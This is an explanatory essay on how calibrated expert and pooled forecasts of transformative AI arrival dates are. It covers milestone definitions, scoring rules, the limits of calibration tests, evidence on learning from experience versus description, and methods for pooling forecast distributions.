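# How well calibrated are expert and pooled forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive?

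## What it means for a timeline forecast to be calibrated

Forecasts of when artificial intelligence (AI) will match or surpass human workers come from AI researchers and generalist forecasters, and may be individual or pooled into a single curve. Nobody can name the year with confidence, so more careful forecasters give probabilities, such as a small chance by one date and an even chance by a later one. Such a forecast can be wrong about the central date or about how much doubt surrounds it, and calibration mainly concerns the amount of doubt. A forecaster is calibrated if her stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the events to which she gives a 70% chance happen. Applying this definition to AI timelines takes some care because the arrival of such AI can happen at most once.

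### Reading the curve

A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date at which a defined milestone arrives. Forecasters usually draw it as a cumulative curve, which shows the probability that the milestone will have arrived by each year. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% by 2030, 50% by 2042 and 90% by 2080. Her median is 2042, the year in which the curve crosses 50%. Her 80% interval runs from the 10% point in 2030 to the 90% point in 2080, with a 10% chance that the milestone comes earlier and a 10% chance that it comes later or never. The interval extends 12 years before the median and 38 years after it. This kind of asymmetry is common because the early dates can't fall before the present, while the late dates have no limit. A forecaster who doubts that the milestone will ever arrive can let the curve level off below 100%, and if it levels off below 90%, the 80% interval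 has no end date.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) collected forecasts in roughly this form from 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. The other half gave the probability that it would be reached within fixed numbers of years. For one very demanding milestone, the averaged curve reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047.

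### Which milestone

That milestone was *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." The same survey also covered *full automation of labour* (FAOL), the point at which, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) has no settled definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), mostly uses the term for systems that do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, over a wide range of domains. *Transformative AI* is defined by its consequences. Holden Karnofsky defined it in 2016 as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, and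 modellers often turn this into a number, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. As Grace and colleagues point out, AI could transform the economy without being general. A general system could also stay inside the company that built it for some time without transforming anything.

The dates depend heavily on how the milestone is labelled. The averaged curve for HLMI crosses 50% in 2047, and the one for FAOL crosses it in 2116. The gap is odd, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and Grace and colleagues do not claim to know the reason. Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment on top of capability, but the question's wording rules out that reading, because it instructed respondents to consider feasibility and leave adoption aside.

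The same label can refer to two different milestones. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported an even chance of HLMI around 2040–2050 and a nine in ten chance by 2075. Their survey defined HLMI as machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", a much lower bar than doing every task better and more cheaply than humans. Their median is close to 2047, but because the milestones differ, this does not show that expert opinion stood still.

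Whether a forecast is right also depends on what counts as arrival. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it begins to have measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. Two dates are comparable only if they refer to the same milestone, and a forecaster's record on one milestone is at best indirect evidence of their accuracy on another.

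### Calibration, sharpness and two ways to miss

*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) treats calibration as a joint property of the forecasts and the outcomes. *Sharpness*, meaning how narrow the forecast distributions are, depends only on the forecasts, so anyone can measure it as soon as the forecaster makes them. The paper recommends maximising sharpness subject to calibration, because a narrow interval is useful only if the truth falls inside it as often as the forecaster claims.

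The simplest measure of calibration for intervals is the *hit rate*, the share of stated intervals that contain the true value. A person's 80% intervals should have a hit rate of 80%. *Overprecision* means stating more certainty than one's accuracy supports, which produces a hit rate below the stated level. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) distinguish it from two other kinds of overconfidence: overestimating one's own performance and overrating oneself relative to other people. A forecaster can avoid both and still state intervals that are too narrow. In the laboratory studies they cite, 90% intervals contained the correct answer less than half the time.

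But a low hit rate does not prove overprecision, because medians that are consistently too early or too late can also cause it. Suppose two forecasters, Anna and Ben, each answer many questions about dates with 80% intervals that run ten years either side of the median, and their errors follow a normal distribution. Anna's medians are right on average, but the outcomes scatter around them twice as widely as her intervals imply. Ben's intervals are the right width, but events arrive on average ten years before his medians. Their hit rates are almost the same, at about 48% for Anna and 49% for Ben. Anna's misses fall on both sides of her intervals, so she should widen them. Nearly all of Ben's misses fall before his intervals open, so he should shift them earlier.

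Gneiting and colleagues describe a more general version of this check. For each outcome, it takes the cumulative probability that the forecaster had assigned up to the value that came true. If she is calibrated, these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. If her distributions are too narrow, the probabilities tend to pile up at both ends, giving a U-shaped histogram. A hump in the middle means her distributions are too wide, and a triangle leaning to one side means they are biased.

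In practice, misplaced medians and overly narrow intervals overlap as faults. A forecaster who suspects that her medians may be off should widen her intervals, and Soll, Palley and colleagues, in *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, trace overprecision to people's failure to do this properly. The experiments in *Wide of the Mark* support a similar conclusion. When people forecast chance events drawn from known distributions, they spread their probabilities too widely, so a general tendency to make distributions too narrow cannot fully explain low hit rates.

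### Scoring a forecast

Hit rates are easy to game. A forecaster could answer "between now and the year 5000" four times out of five, give an absurd interval the fifth time, and finish with a hit rate of about 80%. Scoring rules remove this loophole by taking sharpness into account as well. For yes-or-no questions the most common is the Brier score,

$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the stated probability and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The rule is *proper*, which means that a forecaster minimises her expected penalty by stating what she really believes.

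For a whole curve over dates there is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), also proper:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,x)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(y)-\mathbf{1}\{y\ge x\}\bigr)^2\,dy$$

Here $F$ is the forecaster's cumulative curve, $x$ is the date on which the milestone arrives, and the indicator is 0 before that date and 1 from then on. At each date $y$, the squared term is the Brier score for the question "has the milestone arrived by $y$?", so the CRPS adds up Brier scores across all dates. It is measured in years, and for a forecaster who puts all her probability on one date, it equals the number of years by which she was off.

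Suppose two forecasters both have a median of 2050, but one spreads her probability evenly over 2030–2070 and the other spreads his evenly over 2045–2055. If the milestone arrives in 2050, the wide forecast scores 3.3 years and the narrow one 0.8, where lower is better. If it arrives in 2032, they score 11.4 and 16.3. The narrow forecast therefore scores better if the milestone arrives near the median, but worse if it arrives far from it. If an AI forecaster leaves some probability on "never", the integral used to compute the score becomes infinite, so the scorer has to choose an end date. On Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, forecasters draw their curve within a fixed range and, where the range is open-ended, put any remaining probability outside it.

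Good calibration does not guarantee a good Brier score, because the score also depends on how predictable the events are. On events whose true probability is $p$, a perfectly calibrated forecaster has an expected Brier score of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at 50%, 0.21 at 70% and 0.09 at 90%. Metaculus staff use this point to defend their platform's record on AI questions, arguing that a score not far below 0.25 may reflect hard questions rather than poor judgement. An overconfident forecaster can also score well. Someone who says 100% about events that happen 95% of the time has an expected score of only 0.05.

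A simulation by Gneiting and colleagues shows the same gap for continuous quantities. In each of 10,000 rounds, the computer draws a number from a standard normal distribution, then draws the outcome from a normal distribution centred on that number with variance 1. An ideal forecaster sees the number and states the correct distribution. A "climatological" forecaster ignores it and states the same long-run distribution, with variance 2, every time. Both are calibrated when judged by hit rates, since their 90% intervals contained the outcome 90.0% and 90.7% of the time, respectively. But the climatological forecaster's intervals were 4.65 wide on average, against 3.29 for the ideal forecaster, and her CRPS was worse, at 0.78 against 0.56. In roughly the same way, hit rates alone would not distinguish an AI forecaster who knows only how long large technologies have tended to take from one who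 also understands where AI stands today.

### How many outcomes a test needs

Suppose a forecaster gives 80% intervals on ten unrelated questions. If she is calibrated, her number of hits follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of five or fewer is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{5}\binom{10}{k}\,0.8^{k}\,0.2^{10-k}\approx 0.033$$

or about 3%. Five hits out of ten is therefore decent evidence against her. Seven hits is hardly evidence at all, since a calibrated forecaster gets seven or fewer about 32% of the time. Nor does the test reliably catch the guilty. A forecaster whose real hit rate is only 50% will still score six or more hits 38% of the time.

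A single arrival date provides little evidence about whether a forecaster is calibrated. HLMI will arrive at most once, and a forecaster's 80% interval either contains the date or does not. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the forecaster is calibrated and that her true hit rate is 50%. A miss should raise the observer's probability of overprecision from 50% to about 71%, and a hit should lower it to about 38%. The observer may wait decades for this result, and the interval will provide no other evidence.

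Splitting a forecast into yearly probabilities does not get around this problem. A forecaster who states a probability for every year from 2030 to 2069 has made forty yes-or-no forecasts and will eventually have forty Brier scores, but a single date determines all forty outcomes. Surveying more people does not help much either. Grace and colleagues collected 1,714 usable answers about HLMI, and the same date will determine how accurate each one was. If HLMI comes early, a large share of the respondents' intervals may miss together, and that alone would not show whether AI researchers habitually make their intervals too narrow or only placed this milestone too late.

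Nearer milestones provide many forecasts to check, but errors in those forecasts are likely to be related. Grace and colleagues included 39 narrower tasks in their survey, among them building a payment-processing site, fine-tuning a language model and folding laundry. Computing power, investment and better algorithms affect many of these dates, so someone who underestimates the growth of computing power will tend to predict dates that are too late for all of them. Metaculus staff treat their AI questions as independent when simulating how much scores might vary by luck, but they also note that a mistake about a basic driver such as access to hardware can lead to errors in forecasts of other things. Gneiting and colleagues warn more generally that dependence between outcomes often hinders formal tests of calibration.

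Simple arithmetic gives a sense of the damage. If the hits on any two of $n$ questions have correlation $\rho$, the observed hit rate is as noisy as one from

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent questions. With ten questions and a correlation of 0.5 this comes to 1.8. The 0.5 is an assumption for the sake of illustration, but a correlation of only 0.2 still brings ten questions down to 3.6. In a standard model of correlated hits (the beta-binomial) with $\rho=0.5$, a perfectly calibrated forecaster gets five or fewer hits out of ten about 19% of the time instead of 3%. More questions of the same kind would not rescue the test, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $1/\rho$, which here is two. Questions from different periods, with different forces at work, would do more good than a longer list from the same few years.

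### Two ways of arriving at a forecast

People can forecast AI dates in two ways. In *sequential learning*, a person forms and revises a forecast as she sees outcomes one at a time. She predicts which tasks AI will manage by next year, sees what happens, and adjusts both her dates and the width of her intervals. In *summary-based reasoning*, a person starts from a description of what experts believe, such as a survey median of 2047 or a pooled curve, and adopts it, perhaps with some adjustment. The sequential learner gets feedback on her own hit rate, but if her outcomes all come from AI, the correlation problem applies to her too, and several years of experience may contain only a few independent lessons. The summary-based reasoner draws on many people's knowledge but gets no feedback on how far to trust it.

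No published study seems to have directly tested which of them is better calibrated about AI timelines, by having comparable groups forecast AI dates in these two ways and then scoring the results. The relevant evidence comes from laboratory tasks and questions with short horizons, so any conclusion drawn from it about a date decades away is an inference.

Most forecasters do some of both. Grace and colleagues recommend combining several noisy methods, including extrapolating trends, looking at classes of similar past events, and aggregating the judgements of experts and professional forecasters. A researcher who answers a survey has watched results come in for years and probably also has a fair idea of what her colleagues think. A reader who takes the survey median and moves it earlier after a surprising model release is also mixing the two. In practice, forecasters usually have to decide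 how much weight to give each.

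## The case for learning from outcomes as they arrive

The main reason to trust sequential learning is that it gives forecasters feedback on their own predictions. A second reason is that, in several psychology experiments, people who misjudged a probability problem on paper reasoned well after watching the outcomes come in.

### Reading about chances and watching them

*Experience and description* (Hertwig, Hogarth and Lejarraga, 2018) defines *description* as a full or partial symbolic summary someone else provides, and *experience* as the understanding a person gains by interacting with the environment. A survey median or a pooled curve of AI dates is a description, while a forecaster's own run of hits and misses is experience.

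The maternity ward problem, a textbook puzzle, shows why the difference might matter. A large hospital has 45 births a day and a small one has 15, and the puzzle asks which has more days when over 60% of the babies are boys. The small hospital has about 55 such days a year and the large one about 25, because percentages vary more in small groups. Many people answer that the two should be about the same. Someone who watched a simulated year of births, one day at a time, would probably notice the gap between the hospitals without knowing any statistics.

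Hogarth and Soyer (2011), in *Sequentially Simulated Outcomes*, tested this idea with seven well-known probability problems. Their participants ranged from the statistically naive to the well trained, and answered with and without seeing simulated outcomes appear one after another. The design let them compare different people as well as the same person's answers under both conditions, as they explain in an earlier version, *Experiencing simulated outcomes* (2010). In a second experiment, participants interpreted a regression analysis, a statistical estimate of how one quantity depends on others, to make investment decisions. In both experiments, even the statistically naive drew accurate inferences after watching the outcomes, and many participants preferred to get the information that way.

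Other experiments support this. In *Experiencing statistical information improves children's and adults' inferences*, children who experienced the information as a sequence made better inferences than adults who read it as text. *Judging From Experience* (Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues, 2011) reported that people predict a time series better after experiencing it than after reading a description. That task is closer to forecasting, though the report is only a conference abstract. *Using simulated experience to make sense of big data* (Hogarth and Soyer, 2015) draws on an experiment with 257 economics scholars and argues that descriptions can mislead even the most knowledgeable readers.

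The contrast may also explain an old disagreement in psychology. Researchers in the 1960s thought people were decent intuitive statisticians, but those in the 1970s found that they made many errors. Schulze and Hertwig (2021), in *A description–experience gap in statistical intuitions*, argue that much of the conflict comes from the tasks, since the earlier researchers tended to let participants sample outcomes and the later ones gave them word problems.

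Bad descriptions may account for some of this advantage. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) found that Bayesian problems become easier when the text gives frequencies, such as "8 out of 10", instead of probabilities. *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots* (Hullman, Resnick and Adar, 2015) tested animated draws from a distribution against static charts. Animation helped a great deal with plots of two or three quantities, but static charts worked about as well for most questions about a single quantity. A timeline forecast concerns a single quantity, the arrival date, so animating it might add little. A review of health communication that covered simulated experience gives its conclusion in its title, *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability*.

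A more basic difficulty in applying these results to AI is that a simulator of hospital births works from the correct probabilities, and nobody has those for the arrival of HLMI. In *Communicating forecasts* (2015), Hogarth and Soyer suggest that forecasters provide simulation models along with their probability distributions. For AI, such a model could draw dates from a pooled expert curve, such as 2033, 2071 and 2046. A reader who watched a few hundred draws would get a good sense of how wide the curve is. But the draws would reflect only the experts' beliefs, so she couldn't tell from them whether the curve is too narrow.

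### When experience is kind

Hogarth and Soyer call experience *kind* when it is valid and *wicked* when it is misleading, and they call a description *transparent* when people understand it well. In their view, a transparent description is better than wicked experience, but kind experience may be better than a description that is hard to understand. In practice, experience is kind when outcomes arrive promptly, the learner sees failures as well as successes, and the cases she learns from resemble the ones she must judge. Rain forecasters come close to meeting these conditions because they learn the next day whether it rained.

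AI timelines do badly on all of these conditions. The outcome that matters most may be decades away. Companies have more reason to publicise models that pass a hard exam than models that fail it, so forecasters who learn from announcements see a skewed sample. The tasks researchers can test AI on today are a small and perhaps unrepresentative part of "every task". *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* warns more generally that personal experience can mislead when risks are rare, delayed and noisy, and people get no feedback on events that did not occur.

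The descriptions are also hard to interpret. A reader who saw only the 2023 survey's date for HLMI, or only its much later date for full automation of labour, could easily read too much into it. AI timelines therefore combine opaque description with unkind experience, a case in which Hogarth and Soyer's rule favours neither.

### Four years of forecasting

The best evidence from real forecasts comes from a geopolitical tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, sponsored between 2011 and 2015. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied 515 forecasters who worked alone on 481 questions. Forecasters could change their probabilities at any time until a question closed, and the median question stayed open for 81 days.

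The researchers measured three habits. Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance that a president will leave office by a certain date, later enters 25% again, then 45%, and finally 9%. Her *frequency* is 3, because the repeated 25% does not count. Her *magnitude* is the average size of her revisions, here 28 percentage points. Her *confirmation* rate is 25%, because one of her four entries repeated the one before. To avoid measuring habits and accuracy on the same questions, they split each forecaster's questions at random into two halves, measured habits on one half and accuracy on the other, and repeated this 50 times.

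The table gives the Brier scores their model predicts for an untrained forecaster who is one standard deviation below or above average on one habit and average on the other two. Their scores run from 0 to 2, double the range used earlier, and lower is still better. A forecaster who is average on all three habits scores 0.36.

| Habit | Low value | Score | High value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
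| Forecasts per question | 1.1 | 0.39 | 2.8 | 0.33 |
| Average size of revision | 10 points | 0.33 | 31 points | 0.39 |
| Share of entries that repeat the last one | 1% | 0.35 | 37% | 0.37 |

The most accurate forecasters revised often, in small steps, and seldom re-entered the same number. These are correlations, and frequent revisions and small revisions seem to be linked to accuracy for different reasons. Frequent revisers were no better than others on their first forecasts but much better on their last, which fits the idea that they learned while the question was open. People who made small revisions were more accurate from the start and had less to correct. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's forecasts with revisions 30% smaller, accuracy got worse by up to 4%, so telling people to make smaller revisions would probably not help.

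Even the link between frequent updating and accuracy has other possible explanations. Frequent updaters also logged in more, clicked on more news links and already knew more about politics. Most questions asked whether something would happen by a deadline, and usually it did not, so forecasters may also have improved their scores just by lowering their probabilities as the deadline approached. On the remaining questions, frequent updaters were still more accurate, though the sample was smaller. Among superforecasters, who averaged 5.1 forecasts per question, the link was weaker and could be due to chance.

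At the start of each season, the tournament's organisers also randomly assigned about half of the participants to an hour of training in base rates, combining sources and revising forecasts in response to news. Training improved accuracy by roughly 8–10%. Trained forecasters' revisions were 12% smaller on average and 15% more frequent, though the difference in frequency could be chance. In a statistical breakdown, smaller revisions accounted for 29% of the training's benefit, with a 95% confidence interval from 9% to 55%. More frequent revisions accounted for 17%, with an interval that just includes zero.

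Randomisation justifies the claim that training improved accuracy. It gives weaker support to the claim that smaller revisions contributed, because revision habits weren't randomly assigned. If training taught people to make better first forecasts, their revisions would shrink and their scores would improve even if smaller revisions did nothing for accuracy. The training also included a lesson in base rates, which are summaries of past cases, so the improvement can't be credited to sequential learning alone.

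Most of these results are about accuracy, and calibration is only one part of that. Atanasov and colleagues split the Brier score into its components for four groups of forecasters:

$$\text{Brier score}=\text{calibration error}-\text{discrimination}+\text{uncertainty}$$

*Discrimination* measures how well a forecaster's probabilities separate events that happen from those that do not, and *uncertainty* depends only on the questions. Forecasters who made frequent, small revisions scored 0.002 (calibration) − 0.293 (discrimination) + 0.583 (uncertainty) = 0.292. Those who made infrequent, large ones scored 0.023 − 0.174 + 0.583 = 0.432. Calibration accounts for 0.021 (15%) of the 0.140 gap, and discrimination accounts for the rest.

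Still, the calibration results favour frequent revision. Among people who made large revisions, calibration error was 0.014 for those who revised frequently and 0.023 for those who revised infrequently. Among people who made small revisions, it was 0.002 and 0.010 respectively. Applying this to AI timelines requires two inferences. The first is from yes-or-no questions a few months ahead to date intervals that span decades. The second is needed because tournament forecasters mostly revised in response to news about questions that were still open, whereas sequential learning, strictly speaking, means revising after outcomes.

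### What a complete summary leaves for experience to add

A small calculation shows how far the order of events can matter to someone who makes no mistakes. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. Each year AI either meets a set milestone or misses it, with a 0.7 chance of meeting it in the fast world and 0.3 in the slow one, and within each world the years are independent. AI meets the milestone in the first two years and misses it in the third. A sequential learner who applies Bayes' rule each year starts at 50% for the fast world and moves to 70%, then 84%, then back to 70%. The last figure is

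$$\frac{0.5\times0.7^2\times0.3}{0.5\times0.7^2\times0.3+0.5\times0.3^2\times0.7}=\frac{0.0735}{0.105}=0.70$$

A second person was away for all three years and on her return reads only that AI met the milestone in two of them. Two successes in three years can occur in three different orders, so in each world this result is three times as likely as any one order. The factor of three cancels, and she also arrives at 70%. With $s$ successes and $f$ failures, the odds on the fast world are $(7/3)^{s-f}$ in any order, so the first person gained no advantage from watching the results arrive year by year.

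So if experience does help, either the summary must omit something or people must misread it. Omissions are easy to find. For example, if the returning traveller had read only that AI met the milestone "in most years", she would have to allow for three successes as well as two, and a perfect reasoner would then say 78%.

The order of results can also be informative if the chance of success changes over time. Suppose that in the fast world the chance of success rises from 0.3 in the first year to 0.6 and then 0.9, while in the slow world it stays at 0.3. After a miss followed by two successes, the probability of the fast world is 86%, but after two successes followed by a miss it is 22%, even though the one-line summary is the same in both cases. This matters for AI because much of the disagreement about timelines is over whether progress is speeding up, and a count of successes without dates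 leaves out the evidence on that question. A summary that listed each year's result would include that evidence, and the traveller would again do as well as the person who stayed.

The published median of an expert survey leaves out the outcomes the experts had seen, their reasons, and how much of their evidence they had in common. Answers given in October 2023 also can't reflect anything that happened afterwards. A forecaster who has followed the outcomes since then has information that the survey lacks, though a newer or fuller summary would supply it too.

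People misread summaries, as Hogarth and Soyer's participants did, but they also misread evidence that arrives in sequence. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) reports that people move too far on weak evidence and not far enough on strong evidence. If AI forecasters do the same, they will overreact to the many small benchmark gains and underreact to the rare result that ought to change their minds. The traveller with her one line of text avoids overreacting to the small gains because she never sees them separately.

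Using both methods can lead a reader to count the same evidence twice. Suppose experts watch the first two successes and report an 84% probability of the fast world. If a reader who saw the same successes adopts the experts' figure and then updates on those successes, she arrives at 97% although nothing new has happened. Anyone who moves a survey median earlier because of an impressive result needs to know whether the respondents had already seen it.

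### Too few cases

People who learn from experience usually stop sampling too soon. In the standard experiment, a participant faces two boxes with unknown payoffs, draws from them for as long as she likes at no cost, and then makes one choice that determines her payoff. Another group reads the payoffs and probabilities instead. The difference between the two groups' choices is the *description–experience gap*. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled more than 70,000 such choices by over 6,000 people.

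In one early study they cite, participants chose between a sure $3 and an 80% chance of $4. Among those who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 88% of those who sampled outcomes, who chose as if the 20% chance of getting nothing hardly counted. Across all the data, the gap between reading and sampling averaged 10 or 13 percentage points, depending on the measure. It was about 20 points when one option was safe, and on one measure it almost disappeared when both were risky.

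The largest cause was small samples. The median participant drew 20 times from the two boxes together, and in 36% of trials people never saw at least one of the possible outcomes. Most people who draw a small sample see a rare event less often than its true rate. For example, ten draws from a box with a 10% outcome will miss that outcome 35% of the time. Wulff and colleagues found that a gap remained even after they had nearly eliminated this sampling error, so there must be other causes too.

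These were choices between small gambles, and the people who read the odds were not a neutral standard, because they tended to choose as if they gave rare events too much weight. The arithmetic still applies to AI. Suppose a shock, such as a long interruption in the supply of advanced chips, has a 5% chance of occurring in any year. Someone who has followed AI for ten years has about a 60% chance of never having seen one. If she bases her forecast on what she has seen, she may leave the shock out and end her interval too early, whereas a written list of risks would at least include it. Hertwig and colleagues note that it is hard to learn from events that could have happened but did not. They also point out that a description can cover things nobody has experienced, and HLMI is one of them.

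### Milestones as feedback

A defender of sequential learning can reply that forecasters can get feedback on their AI forecasts before HLMI arrives. The 2023 survey asked about 39 narrower tasks, and a forecaster who gives dates for such tasks can begin checking them within a few years. She can learn from the pattern of her misses whether to shift her intervals or widen them.

Forecasters can get some feedback before a milestone resolves. Atanasov and colleagues suggest that the way people revise their forecasts could be an early sign of skill on questions that resolve far in the future, such as those about disruptive technologies. They also use a test by Augenblick and Rabin. If a forecaster updates correctly, her squared revisions to a probability should add up, on average, to $p(1-p)$ by the time the question resolves, where $p$ is her first forecast. Suppose she starts at 10% for HLMI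 by 2040 and then moves to 40%, 15% and 45%. Her squared revisions already total 0.24, against an expected 0.09. This may be bad luck on one question, but if it happens on many questions, she is overreacting. In the tournament, people who made large revisions exceeded the benchmark by 0.074 on average, compared with 0.006 for those who made small ones.

Even so, lessons from the tournament may not apply to AI. Atanasov and colleagues warn that their results may not hold where large shifts are far more common, as in clinical drug trials, where data arrive in a few highly informative steps. AI news may be more like this, with months of minor results and then a model that warrants a large change in forecasts. If so, a forecaster who had trained herself to update her forecasts in small steps would respond too slowly.

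The larger limitation is that milestones inform a long-range forecast only through an assumption about how the two are connected. In the example of the two worlds, say HLMI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2050 in the fast world and a 20% chance in the slow one. The forecaster starts at 40%. She moves to 48% after two successes and a miss, and to 59% after seven successes in ten years. By then she is almost certain she is in the fast world, and further milestones will hardly change her forecast. But the milestones don't test the 60% or the 20%. If the true figure for the fast world is 30%, her forecast will be almost twice as high as it should be, and another ten years of milestones won't reveal the mistake. To check the two figures, she needs other evidence, such as the history of other technologies or the judgement of people who know different parts of the field.

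## The case for relying on pooled expert distributions

Most readers see forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive as a pool, a single probability curve that combines many individual ones. The argument for relying on a pool is that it can draw on specialists in chip manufacturing, training methods, robotics and the labour market, since no one person knows all four equally well. How much to trust the pool depends on the formula used to combine the curves, how well calibrated the individual curves are, and how correlated the experts' errors are.

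### Why pooling helps

Suppose experts' central dates for a milestone are right on average, but a typical expert misses by 15 years and their errors are independent. The average of ten such dates typically misses by $15/\sqrt{10}$, or about 4.7 years, because early and late errors partly cancel.

Averaging experts' dates reduces error only if the experts *bracket* the truth, meaning that their forecasts fall on both sides of it. Say one expert names 2032 and another 2060. If the milestone arrives in 2046, each is off by 14 years and their average is exactly right. If it arrives in 2080, they are off by 48 and 20 years, so their average error is 34 years, the same as the error of their average date. *Quantile Evaluation, Sensitivity to Bracketing, and Sharing Business Payoffs* builds this condition into a scoring rule, under which a group's combined forecast should score better than a randomly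 chosen member's only when the members bracket the outcome.

Pooling also limits the damage from individual experts' blind spots. Suppose nine out of ten experts ignore the chance of a long stall and give no probability to arrival after 2080, while the tenth gives it 30%. The average is 3%. That may still be too low, but a reader who consulted one expert at random would probably get an estimate of zero.

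### Averaging the probabilities

The most common rule is the *linear pool*, which averages the forecasters' cumulative probabilities at each date:

$$F_{\text{LP}}(y)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_iF_i(y)$$

The weights $w_i$ add up to 1 and are usually equal. The averaged curves from the 2023 survey of AI researchers are linear pools.

To draw a date from a linear pool, one can pick an expert at random and then draw from her curve. The result varies partly because each curve has some spread and partly because the experts' curves have different centres. With means $\mu_i$, variances $\sigma_i^2$ and a pooled mean $\bar\mu$, the two parts simply add:

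$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{LP}}=\sum_i w_i\sigma_i^2+\sum_i w_i(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2$$

For two equally weighted experts, the second part is $(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2/4$.

Suppose expert A's forecast is a normal distribution with a mean of 2032 and a standard deviation of 4 years, and expert B's has a mean of 2060 and a standard deviation of 10. (Normal distributions keep the arithmetic simple, though nearly a tenth of A's lies in the past.) If the pool weights them equally, its variance is the average variance within the two forecasts, $(16+100)/2=58$, plus the variance between their means, $28^2/4=196$. The total is 254, and more than three quarters of it comes from the experts' disagreement. The pool's standard deviation is about 16 years, larger than either expert's. Its 80% interval runs from about 2029 to 2068, and its curve has two humps, one for each expert.

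*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2024) proves that, for a family of scoring rules that includes the Brier score and the CRPS, the pool's score equals the average of the forecasters' scores minus a measure of how much they disagree. This gain from pooling is the same whatever happens. For A and B, it is 5.0 years of CRPS. The table shows the scores for three possible arrival dates, with lower being better. Its last row uses a different rule, explained below.

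| Forecast | 80% interval | Score if 2032 | Score if 2046 | Score if 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2027–2037 | 0.9 | 11.7 | 25.7 |
| B | 2047–2073 | 22.4 | 9.1 | 2.3 |
| Linear pool | 2029–2068 | 6.6 | 5.4 | 9.0 |
| Quantile average | 2037–2055 | 10.2 | 1.6 | 10.2 |

If the milestone arrives in 2032, the pool does much worse than expert A. It is guaranteed only to beat the two experts' average performance, which is what matters to someone who can't tell in advance which one to believe.

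### Averaging the dates

*Quantile averaging* works along the other axis. It takes the date that each forecaster gives for a certain probability and averages those dates:

$$F_{\text{QA}}^{-1}(u)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_iF_i^{-1}(u)$$

A's 10% date is about 2027 and B's is about 2047, so the pooled 10% date is about 2037. Averaging the two dates at every probability gives another normal curve, because quantile averaging preserves a shape that the inputs share (*Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, 2026). The pooled curve is centred on 2046 with a standard deviation of 7 years, the average of 4 and 10.

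The resulting 80% interval, about 2037 to 2055, excludes the central dates of both experts. A gives those years a probability of about 10% and B about 30%, so quantile averaging assigns 80% to a period that both experts consider unlikely. The interval's width also doesn't depend on how far apart the experts' dates are. If B's curve moved a century later, to 2160, the averaged curve would move 50 years later and its interval would still be 18 years wide.

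The force of this objection depends on why A and B disagree. If each is a little off for separate reasons, the truth probably lies between their forecasts, and quantile averaging is the suitable method. If they hold rival theories of AI progress, one roughly right and the other wrong, the truth is unlikely to lie in the middle, and the linear pool is more suitable. Disagreement over AI timelines seems to involve a fair amount of both.

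### Medians, trimming and odds

A pooler can take the *median* of the forecasters' probabilities at each date instead of their mean. The two are the same with two forecasters, so this example needs a third, expert C, whose curve is centred on 2045 with a standard deviation of 8 years. C's probability lies between A's and B's at every future date, so the median pool is identical to C's forecast, with an 80% interval of 2035 to 2055. The pool would not change however far B's forecast moved towards later dates. Using the median therefore protects the pool from careless answers, but it can also discard a warning. If 40% of experts give the milestone a 30% chance by 2030 and the rest give it no chance, the mean is 12% and the median is zero.

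The median is convenient because it gives the same curve whether the pooler works with probabilities or dates. Adamczewski (2024) chose it for this reason when he reanalysed the 2023 survey in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* reports that the median is better calibrated than the mean of probabilities when the experts are independent and well calibrated.

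*Trimming* is a compromise between the mean and the median. The pooler removes the earliest and latest forecasts and averages the rest, which narrows the pool. Removing all but the middle forecast gives the median. If the pool is too narrow, the pooler can instead remove forecasts from the middle and keep the outer ones.

Another option is the *geometric mean of odds*. The pooler converts each probability to odds, multiplies the odds together and takes the $n$th root:

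$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/n}$$

The geometric mean of odds is appealing because it responds to changes in very small and very large probabilities. In an example from Adamczewski, two forecasters give 1% and 10%, and then the first lowers their estimate to 0.1%. The arithmetic mean barely moves, from 5.5% to 5.05%, although one forecaster now considers the event ten times less likely. The geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%.

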